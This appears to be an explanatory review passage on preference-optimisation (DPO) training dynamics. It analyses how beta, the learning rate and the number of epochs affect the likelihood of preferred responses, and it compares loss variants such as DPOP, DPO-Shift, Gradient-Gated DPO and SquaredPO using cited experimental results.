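Even with the same model and preference pairs, beta, the learning rate and the number of training steps all affect how far DPO moves the model, so each can change how much the preferred response's likelihood falls. Few papers vary one of these settings alone and report log-probabilities, so it is harder to establish whether they can also turn the fall into a rise.

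### Beta's two roles

Published advice on beta is contradictory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a beta of 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative", and recommends 0.5 for safety training that must not damage a model's other abilities. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which gives each pair its own beta, describes the opposite effect, with larger values producing stronger updates and smaller ones keeping the model closer to the reference model. Both descriptions have a basis because beta affects DPO in two ways.

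One effect of beta is to scale the gradient. A training step moves the parameters in the direction β · σ(−m) · (g⁺ − g⁻). At the start, σ(−m) is 0.5 for any beta, so cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the initial gradient ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent, the first steps would then be a tenth as long. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) analyses this kind of training and sets the learning rate on the order of 1/β², which would allow a rate 100 times higher at a beta of 0.01 than at 0.1.

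However, developers seldom train language models with plain gradient descent. They use Adam or a relative such as RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a gradient entry is typically 0.02 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.002 at 0.01, the division gives about 1 in both cases, and the learning rate alone sets the step size. Beta's effect on the gradient's scale should therefore largely cancel. This is an inference from how the optimisers work, and none of the sweeps below tests it directly. The cancellation fails when pairs in the same batch have different betas, as in *SP^2DPO*, where a pair with a larger beta influences the update more than the others, at least until its margin grows.

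Beta also has an effect that the optimiser does not cancel. The margin is beta times the growth of the gap between the two log-probabilities, so beta sets how many nats the gap must grow before the loss is close to zero.

| Beta | Gap growth for a margin of 3 | Margin after 30 nats of growth | Loss at that point | Weight σ(−m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 nats | 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
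| 0.1 | 30 nats | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 300 nats | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |

Once the margin between a pair's preferred and rejected responses has grown by 30 nats, the pair has almost no influence on training at a beta of 0.5, but at 0.01 it keeps 85 percent of its initial weight. With Adam, a small beta therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, and the guide's word "aggressive" describes it better.

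### What the gap calculation predicts

The single-step approximation also shows how much of the gap's growth comes from the preferred response. Dividing the change in its log-probability by the growth of the gap gives

change in ln π_θ(y⁺|x) / growth of the gap ≈ ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ ) / ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²

For a small gradient step, beta, the learning rate and σ(−m) all cancel from the ratio of the change in the preferred response's log-probability to the change in the gap between the two responses. To a first approximation, beta determines how far the gap has to grow, while the gradients determine whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely as the gap grows.

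In the invented pair from the first section, the preferred response's log-likelihood fell by 10 nats while the gap grew by 30, or a third of a nat for each nat of gap. If that ratio stayed constant, reaching a margin of 3 would lower the preferred response's log-likelihood by 2 nats at a beta of 0.5, 10 nats at 0.1 and 100 nats at 0.01. By the same reasoning, if the preferred response's log-likelihood rises, a smaller beta should make the rise larger.

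DPO's ideal solution also depends on beta, because a smaller beta concentrates more probability on the best response. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the log-probability of the middle response, B, falls by 0.3 nats at a beta of 1, by 1.0 at 0.5 and by 8.9 at 0.1.

Real runs can depart from this prediction because developers usually stop after a set number of steps, whatever the margin, and because Adam may cancel beta's effect on the gradient. If it does, runs with different betas should widen the gap at about the same speed early on, when every pair still has nearly its full weight. Their speeds should differ only once the pairs in the larger-beta run have sizeable margins. A short run could therefore produce almost the same fall at a beta of 0.01 as at 0.1, while a long run could produce a fall up to about ten times larger at 0.01.

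The ratio can also change during training, since the gradients change with the model. If the preferred response's likelihood rises at first and falls later, a large beta might make the loss small before the fall begins, while a small beta might keep the likelihood changing past that point. Beta could then affect whether the likelihood ends higher or lower than it started, as well as by how much.

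### Sweeps of beta

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest sweep. The group, which includes DPO co-inventors Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of beta. Every model first went through SFT on TL;DR, then one epoch of DPO on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, with RMSProp and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers repeated the sweep with two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC. They measured each model's KL divergence from the reference model on 256 held-out prompts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those in the dataset.

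A lower beta, which constrains the models less, clearly let them diverge further by the end of training, as expected from the gap calculation. But even at the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further than the larger ones, and IPO generally produced less divergence than DPO.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also plotted each model's win rate against the square root of the negated average implicit reward of held-out preferred summaries. This square root exists only if the average reward is zero or negative, so the plotted models had generally become less likely to write the preferred summaries. As the reward fell, win rates first rose and then declined. The researchers conclude that some loss of likelihood is necessary for improvement under this training recipe, but that too much is associated with worse summaries.

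This is good evidence that beta controls how far a model moves, but weaker evidence of how many nats the preferred response loses at each beta. The formula for the plotted quantity omits beta, but the text's term for it is "implicit reward", which includes beta. The difference matters in a sweep over beta because a fall of 30 nats at a beta of 0.1 and a fall of 300 nats at 0.01 are the same fall in reward.

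The same paper includes a toy experiment at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. A small recurrent network chose paths through a tree with three options at each step. It learned three paths by imitation and was then trained on a single preference between two of them. At all three betas, probability tended to move to paths outside the imitation data, though in one DPO run at 0.1 the preferred path kept much of its probability. The DPO results varied too much between repeated runs for the experiment to show a modest effect of beta.

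In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models, a private one with 7 billion parameters and Cohere's Command R with 35 billion, at six values of beta. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs. They trained for one epoch with Adam and recorded the average log-likelihood per token of held-out preferred responses every 50 steps.

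The preferred responses became less likely over the course of DPO training. On UltraFeedback, the setting with the widest gap between preferred and rejected responses typically also had the lowest preferred likelihood. This would be expected if beta mainly sets how far the gap grows and the preferred response contributes a share of that growth. The results are curves of token averages, so they don't show whether a tenfold cut in beta made the fall two or ten times larger. The paper gives the peak learning rate as either 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. If the rate varied along with beta, the effect of beta would be harder to isolate.

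Neither sweep has published figures for the most extreme case in the table, a beta of 0.01, but Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report a run at that value in *Less is More*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for two epochs on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected for large differences in reward. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400 nats, and that of the rejected responses from −600 to −4,600. The model still answered most questions normally, but it sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped by more than ten points.

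The gap in that run grew by 3,000 nats, ten times what a margin of 3 requires. The average margin was therefore 30, at which a single pair's loss is about 10⁻¹³. The gap may have grown this far because some pairs still had small margins despite the high average, and their updates kept moving the parameters that all responses share. Adam may also have contributed, since it enlarges gradients that have become small and so partly offsets the shrinking weights on each pair's gradient. The gap calculation gives the point at which the loss is already small, but training can widen the gap well beyond it.

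Deng and colleagues attribute the damage to the small beta, which weakens the constraint keeping the model close to the reference model. That fits the sweeps, but one run isn't enough to determine how much of the 1,000-nat fall beta caused. Selecting easily separated pairs may also have contributed.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for log-probabilities in these comparisons because they don't show how the likelihood of preferred responses changed. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tested betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with Llama-7B on HH-RLHF, and a reward model scored the results at 0.609, 0.611 and 0.597. The scores barely changed, although raising beta from 0.05 to 0.2 reduces how much the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses must grow to reach a margin of 3, from 60 nats to 15.

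### Longer training

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* also reports a measurement from epoch 100 of its 1,000-epoch GPT-2 Medium run. The values below are averages over the 100 training pairs, in nats.

| Epoch | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

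The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell by 33.3 nats between epochs 1 and 100, which was 55 percent of the total recorded fall. It fell by another 27.8 nats over the next 900 epochs, so the average rate slowed from about 0.34 nats per epoch to 0.03. The table starts at epoch 1 and omits any earlier change.

The decline in the rejected responses' log-likelihood slowed less: they lost 75.6 nats by epoch 100 and another 102.4 afterwards. For each nat the gap widened, the preferred responses lost 0.79 nats up to epoch 100 and 0.37 after it, so the ratio that the prediction treated as constant fell by about half within one run. The paper doesn't state beta or the learning rate for this run, so the gap can't be converted into a margin.

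Some slowing is expected because pairs lose weight as their margins grow. To see which pairs still mattered, the paper added up each pair's weight σ(−m) over training, in separate runs on 1,000 pairs. In GPT-2 Medium, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 11 percent of the total after one epoch, 32 percent after 100 and 44 percent after 1,000. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, that share rose from 12 to 42 percent between the first and second epochs. Evidently, models can learn very different amounts in an epoch. The GPT-2 run is useful for showing the general trend, but a developer can't use it to predict what two or three epochs would do to a larger model.

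Training length can matter within a single epoch too. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia runs, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that models with a small beta generally wrote their best summaries after a quarter of the data. With batches of 128, that is about 180 steps, shortly after the 150-step learning-rate warm-up ended. For the rest of the epoch, the models' divergence from the reference model kept growing almost continuously while their win rates declined.

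### Curves that rise before they fall

Longer training can also reverse the direction in which the preferred log-probability moves. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and tracked the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses on a set of probe examples. The preferred log-probability rose slowly and then declined, so the same run could have counted as a rise or a fall depending on when training stopped. The rejected log-probability fell throughout.

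They also measured ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻, whose sign determines whether the preferred response's likelihood rises or falls in the single-step approximation. It began positive and later turned negative, consistent with the curve. This links the reversal to a change in how the two responses' gradients overlap, which the log-probabilities alone do not show.

The rise itself may contribute to the later fall. As a token becomes more probable, its log-probability has less room to increase and its gradient usually shrinks. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 4 and g⁺·g⁻ is 3, so the preferred response gains 1 unit. If g⁺ then halves in length without changing direction, ‖g⁺‖² drops to 1 but g⁺·g⁻ drops only to 1.5, so the preferred response loses 0.5. Jian and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, so this is only a possible explanation.

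The reversal doesn't appear in every experiment. In a second experiment, 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" were sampled from the same model, and five correct answers were paired with five incorrect ones. The average log-probability of the correct answers increased and that of the incorrect ones decreased, as a developer would want. The model's most likely answer, which was in neither group, also became more probable.

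The point at which the preferred response's likelihood starts to fall varies too much across Yan and colleagues' tiny network, the vision-language model in *ACPO*, and Qwen to support a general rule about how many training steps are safe.

### Learning rate

The learning rate η cancels from the predicted ratio, just as beta does. If steps are small enough for the approximation to hold, lowering the learning rate for a fixed number of steps should resemble stopping earlier, with both log-probabilities changing less but in the same proportions. The approximation can fail when steps are too large, so a high learning rate might have effects beyond speeding up the run.

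No published study seems to vary only the learning rate and report the preferred log-probability at several values. There are two partial comparisons. In one, Razin and colleagues' experiment with similar and dissimilar pairs, the pattern was much the same at three learning rates. Over 16 steps, a tenfold change in learning rate had less effect on the direction in which the preferred log-probability moved than the choice of pairs did.

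Deng and colleagues avoided the broken text either by lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ or by stopping after the first of two epochs. They say both changes made the falls in log-probability relatively smaller, but give no figures.

Less training would be expected to produce a smaller fall. The lower rate is 60 percent of the original, so if both changes scaled with it, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses would fall by 600 nats instead of 1,000, and the gap would grow by 1,800 nats instead of 3,000. The preferred response would still lose a third of a nat for each nat added to the gap. To show that the lower rate protects the preferred response in some further way, Deng and colleagues would need to report a smaller fall at the same gap. Their finding is still useful as practical advice, because at a beta of 0.01 even 1,800 nats is far more than is needed to make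 the training loss small.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tests every combination of one, two and three epochs, betas of 0.03 and 0.1, and learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. It reports the share of validation pairs that each model ranked correctly rather than the likelihood of the preferred responses, which could have risen or fallen with the same accuracies. After one epoch, the higher rate improved accuracy at both betas, from 78.1 to 80.0 percent and from 79.1 to 80.0. After three epochs it reduced accuracy, from 79.7 to 79.1 percent and from 80.4 to 78.7. This suggests that a higher rate has some of the same effect as extra epochs, although the differences are small.

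### Comparing runs at an equal gap or margin

One can distinguish a gentler method from a run that has learned less by plotting the change in the preferred response's likelihood against the growth of the gap instead of against training steps. If two runs have the same beta, an equal gap also means an equal margin. If their betas differ, plotting against the margin instead of the gap can reverse which run looks gentler.

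Suppose that in one run, with a beta of 0.1, the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows by 30 nats while the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10. In another run, with a beta of 0.5, the gap grows by 6 nats and the preferred log-probability falls by 3. Both runs have a margin of 3, which is beta times the growth in the gap. A developer who wants to reach that margin with the smallest fall would prefer the second run. But its preferred response lost half a nat for each nat of gap growth, compared with a third in the first run, so the larger beta didn't reduce the fall per nat of gap growth.

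Comparing at equal loss is less exact than comparing at equal margin, because the average loss depends on how margins vary between pairs. If every pair has a margin of 3, the average loss is 0.049. If half the pairs have a margin of 0 and half have a margin of 6, the average margin is still 3 but the average loss is 0.348.

The following table applies the equal-gap idea to the runs with suitable figures. The last column shows the preferred response's change divided by the growth of the gap.

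| Run | Beta | Gap growth | Preferred change | Change per nat of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Deng and colleagues | 0.01 | 3,000 | −1,000 | −0.33 |
| Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, *Gradient-Gated DPO* | 0.1 | 14.45 | −11.90 | −0.82 |
| GPT-2 Medium, epochs 1 to 100 | – | 42.3 | −33.3 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 Medium, epochs 100 to 1,000 | – | 74.6 | −27.8 | −0.37 |

The run with the smallest beta has by far the largest fall, but the smallest fall per nat of gap. Its 1,000-nat loss therefore reflects how far the model moved, and isn't evidence that a small beta increases the fall per nat. The table can't show that a small beta reduces this ratio either, because the models, data and training lengths all differ. The two GPT-2 rows show that the ratio can halve just because a run gets longer.

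*Gradient-Gated DPO* allows a fairer comparison because it uses one model, one dataset and one beta. For Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, IPO widened the gap by 8.48 nats and lowered the preferred log-likelihood by 0.95. The paper's own modified DPO widened the gap by the same amount but raised the preferred log-likelihood by 1.17, so the 2.12-nat difference can't come from one method having learned less. Plain DPO widened the gap further and lowered the preferred log-likelihood by 11.90 nats. If that fall was proportional to the growth in the gap, plain DPO would have been down by about 7 nats when its gap had grown by 8.48, well below both alternatives. The actual value could differ because the rate may have changed during the run.

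In the same paper, the average weight of Pythia-410M's pairs shrank by 63.0 percent over the first 4,500 training examples on UltraFeedback and by 43.5 percent on HH-RLHF, so the model was separating the UltraFeedback pairs faster. Yet the log-likelihood of its preferred responses fell about 4.6 nats less on UltraFeedback by the end of training. Beta and the learning rate were the same in both runs, so this difference comes from the data.

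### Controlled and uncontrolled evidence

The settings differ in how well experiments have isolated them.

| Setting | Comparisons within one study | Still dependent on comparing papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta | seven values by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, six by Shi and colleagues | the size of the fall in nats at 0.01 compared with 0.1 |
| Training length | repeated measurements in single runs, including GPT-2 Medium and Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | when a rise turns into a fall in models of different sizes |
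| Learning rate | three values by Razin and colleagues for direction, two by Deng and colleagues for size | any effect at an equal gap |

The evidence on training length is the most direct, because a single run holds the model, data and beta fixed. But most schedules change the learning rate during training, so later steps differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in training length.

The missing experiment on learning rate would take little compute by current standards. It would involve training one SFT model on one dataset at four or five rates, with several random seeds, and logging both log-probabilities every few dozen steps. Each run would need to continue until it reached the same gap, because after a fixed number of steps the runs with lower rates would have learned less and would most likely show a smaller fall.

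## Changes to the loss that keep the preferred response from falling

Developers can try to prevent the fall by selecting different pairs or by changing the loss. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on the TL;DR summaries with nine preference losses, using the same learning rate and one epoch for each.

| Loss | Main difference from DPO | Preferred response | Log-probability plotted |
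| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | – | fell | whole response |
| R-DPO | adjusts the margin for the difference in length | fell | whole response |
| SimPO | compares log-probabilities per token, without a reference model | fell | per token |
| IPO | aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one | fell | per token |
| CPO | drops the reference model and adds an NLL term | rose | whole response |
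| RRHF | penalises only wrongly ranked pairs and adds an NLL term | rose | whole response |
| SLiC-HF | stops widening the gap at a set size and adds an NLL term | rose | whole response |
| DPOP | adds a penalty if the preferred response falls below its reference level | rose | whole response |
| SPPO | gives each response its own target | rose | whole response |

The DPO, R-DPO, SimPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and under all four the likelihood of both responses fell. CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPOP include an explicit term for the preferred response, and its likelihood rose consistently. This agrees with Pang and colleagues' GSM8K run, where adding a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term made the preferred response's likelihood rise instead of fall. SPPO raised the likelihood of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one.

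The SimPO and IPO curves are length-normalised, so the size of their falls can't be compared with the others, and it is less certain that the likelihood of whole responses fell at all. The paper's opening figure contradicts only the DPO result.

### The balance between the two pushes

Yuan and colleagues explain these differences by how strongly each loss pushes on the two responses. A training step moves the parameters in the direction a · g⁺ − b · g⁻, where a and b are the weights on the preferred and rejected responses. To a first approximation,

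change in ln π_θ(y⁺|x) ≈ η · ( a · ‖g⁺‖² − b · g⁺·g⁻ )

change in ln π_θ(y⁻|x) ≈ η · ( a · g⁺·g⁻ − b · ‖g⁻‖² )

DPO always has a = b. Raising a/b helps the preferred response, but if the gradients overlap it also lifts the rejected one. The earlier example in which both responses fell had ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5. With b set to 1 and η left out, other ratios give these changes:

| a/b | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
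| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 21 | +79 | +96 | −17 |

In this example, the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if a/b is between 1.25 and 1.8. Yuan and colleagues suggest setting this ratio to ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, here 1.5, which satisfies both conditions whenever the approximation holds.

At the start of training with a beta of 0.1, the DPO gradient gives the preferred and rejected responses weights of 0.05 each, with opposite signs. Adding an NLL term with a weight of 1 raises the preferred response's weight to 1.05, which is 21 times the size of the rejected response's. This ratio grows as the margin widens, because DPO's own weights shrink.

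Averaging the NLL term over tokens instead of summing it is a small code change, but it can remove most of this effect. For a 200-token response, the averaged term contributes only 0.005, and the starting ratio is 1.1. Two developers who both report an NLL weight of 1 may therefore be using very different losses.

### A toy problem and a small language model

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compared DPO with three alternatives on a problem small enough to track every probability. A randomly initialised two-layer network chose among four responses to each of four prompts. For each prompt, one response was preferred, one was rejected and two did not appear in the training data.

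DPO drove the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses towards zero. DPOP also drove the rejected response's probability towards zero but left the preferred one's about where it started. DPO with an NLL term raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the rejected one's, as did Bounded-DPO, the researchers' own method. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses widened under all four losses.

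DPOP's curve is flat because its penalty applies only while the preferred response is below its reference probability. With the penalty strength Cho and colleagues used in their language-model run, a/b is 6 below that level and 1 above it. A response that DPO would push down therefore tends to stay near its starting probability.

Bounded-DPO limits how much the model can gain by lowering the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces that response's probability with a mixture:

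π_mix(y⁻|x) = λ · π_θ(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y⁻|x)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture is never less than half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap that the loss measures. A margin of 3 at a beta of 0.1 requires a gap of 30 nats, so at least 29.3 must come from raising the preferred response's probability.

Cho and colleagues also prove that the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability under this setting, provided the loss never rises. Their proof covers only a single pair. In a larger dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so some preferred responses can still lose more than half their original probability.

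They then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on one percent of UltraFeedback, roughly 640 pairs, for 100 epochs. DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses. The other three losses, including DPOP, raised the likelihood of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. DPOP had also raised the preferred response's likelihood on TL;DR. Updates from other pairs may have lifted preferred responses above the level at which DPOP's penalty stops, but the experiment didn't test this.

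The NLL run pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards one, so the model was memorising them. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 347, almost as high as DPO's 372, compared with 240 for DPOP and 177 for Bounded-DPO. An NLL term can therefore prevent the fall without keeping the model close to the reference model. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate in many of the chat runs above. After so many passes over the data, these curves are poor evidence about unseen responses.

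### DPO-Shift and its trade-off

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, made a simpler change. They multiplied the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

L = −ln σ( r⁺ − f · r⁻ )

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The ratio a/b becomes 1/f, which is 1.05 for f = 0.95 and 2 for f = 0.5.

Their analysis of a single step predicts a higher preferred likelihood than under DPO if g⁺·g⁻ is positive, and a smaller margin if g⁺·g⁻ is less than ‖g⁻‖². Using Llama 3-8B after SFT, they found that g⁺·g⁻ was positive for 71.4 percent of UltraFeedback's test pairs and less than ‖g⁻‖² for 81.7 percent. For most pairs, then, a smaller f should raise the preferred likelihood but reduce the margin.

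They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and on another preference dataset, Capybara, with values of f from 0.5 to 0.95. Smaller values made preferred responses in the test set more likely but left fewer pairs with a positive margin. At 0.9 and 0.95, Llama's margins on UltraFeedback were close to DPO's, and its preferred responses were still more likely than under DPO. In a further run, even f = 0.99 visibly shifted the likelihood of preferred responses while barely changing the margins.

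Lowering f steadily from 1 to 0.75 during training gave a better balance between preferred-response likelihood and correctly ranked pairs than holding it at 0.75 throughout.

For f = 0.95, Yang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. On preferred test responses, it was 4.475 with DPO-Shift and 18.996 with DPO. The average log-probability was therefore about 1.45 nats per token higher with DPO-Shift, or 290 nats over a 200-token response. Without the starting model's perplexity, we can't tell from these figures whether DPO-Shift raised the likelihood of the preferred responses or only made it fall less.

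This effect is surprisingly large for a 5 percent change in one term, possibly because the preferred response's change is a small difference between two large quantities. If ‖g⁺‖² is 100 and g⁺·g⁻ is 103, that change is −3 under DPO and about +2 with f = 0.95. With f = 1.05 it would be about −8. When Yang and colleagues tried that value on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

A higher likelihood did not reliably mean better answers. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, Llama 3-8B scored 6.513 with DPO, 6.738 with f = 0.9, and 6.118 with f = 0.5.

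### Weakening the push only where it does harm

DPO-Shift applies the same f to every pair at a given step. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead weakens the push on a rejected response only once that response has become improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 · (s − τ)))

In one version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and the threshold τ is 0.10. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1, and close to 0.007 as s approaches zero. The other version sets s to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and τ to 0.005, so the gate never drops below about 0.44.

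The gate also makes the margin in the loss grow more slowly as the rejected response's likelihood falls, so the pair keeps more of its weight and the upward push on the preferred response lasts longer.

The table compares these versions with other losses for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. All values are changes in nats. Cal-DPO, a 2024 method by Teng Xiao and colleagues, adds a term that pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

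| Loss | Preferred responses | Gap | Unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | +14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate using the whole response | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate using the least likely tokens | +1.30 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift had little effect here, though it had a larger one on Llama's perplexity. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell by 1.3 nats less than under DPO, and the gap between preferred and rejected responses was slightly wider. Under Cal-DPO and each of the two gates, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses rose slightly, but the gap was about 40 percent narrower than under DPO, mostly because that of the rejected responses fell by about 7 nats instead of 26.

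With the gate, preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset tested. The largest improvement the paper highlights was for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, where the log-likelihood of preferred responses rose by 11.82 nats instead of falling. The whole-response gate did less well on HH-RLHF when Pythia-410M had first gone through extended SFT. With a lower threshold of 0.03, it hardly activated, and the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 5.42 nats while the gap grew by 11.45. From the same starting point, the token-based gate still raised the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 1.15 nats, with a gap of 8.20.

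### Penalising movement away from the reference

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* introduces SquaredPO, a loss that changes DPO's implicit reward from β · ln t to β · (ln t)/t. Here t is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model.

Dividing by t penalizes a fall in the preferred response's likelihood much more heavily. After a fall of 3 nats, the response's reward is about −60β instead of −3β. A rise increases the reward only slightly, to a peak of 0.37β at one nat, after which the reward declines.

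When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR, the preferred summaries still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred summaries whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 4.21 percent fell further in every later epoch under SquaredPO, compared with nearly all under DPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the share was 1.64 percent under SquaredPO and about a third under DPO.

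SquaredPO also reaches the same margin with a much smaller log-probability gap. At the run's beta of 0.01, if the preferred response's log-probability doesn't change, a margin of 3 requires the rejected response's to fall by about 4.3 nats under SquaredPO and 300 nats under DPO. The gap therefore probably grew much less under SquaredPO, which may explain some of the smaller fall in the preferred response's log-probability.

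### Keeping the total or the ratio steady

Im and colleagues kept the preferred response's likelihood roughly steady with N-DPO, a loss that adds a term to maintain the sum of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities. If a typical token has a probability of 0.61 in each response, the sum is 1.22. If that probability then falls to 0.55 in the rejected response, it must rise to 0.67 in the preferred one to keep the sum the same.

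The term discourages a change in the total but doesn't forbid one, so the curve could stay flat instead of rising. It reduced the fall in likelihood both across whole preferred responses and on the few tokens whose likelihood had fallen most. Im and colleagues also report better reward modelling on several datasets, so the smaller fall didn't weaken the model's ability to rank responses. This ranking result doesn't show whether the margin grew or shrank.

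*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) adjusts the ratio a/b directly during training. Its method, reward calibration, rescales the pushes on the two responses to keep a/b near a moving target, as a developer might aim for 1.5 in the example above. The method can be added to an existing loss, and the paper tests it with DPO and CPO on Pythia-2.8B. It plots the likelihoods of the two responses and the margin with and without calibration.

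Without calibration, the ratio often drifted to or past the edge of its intended range, and the likelihoods often changed in unwanted ways when it did. This supports Yuan and colleagues' account of why the likelihoods move together. It also suggests that no fixed ratio would suit a whole run, since the gradients that determine the right value change as the model learns.
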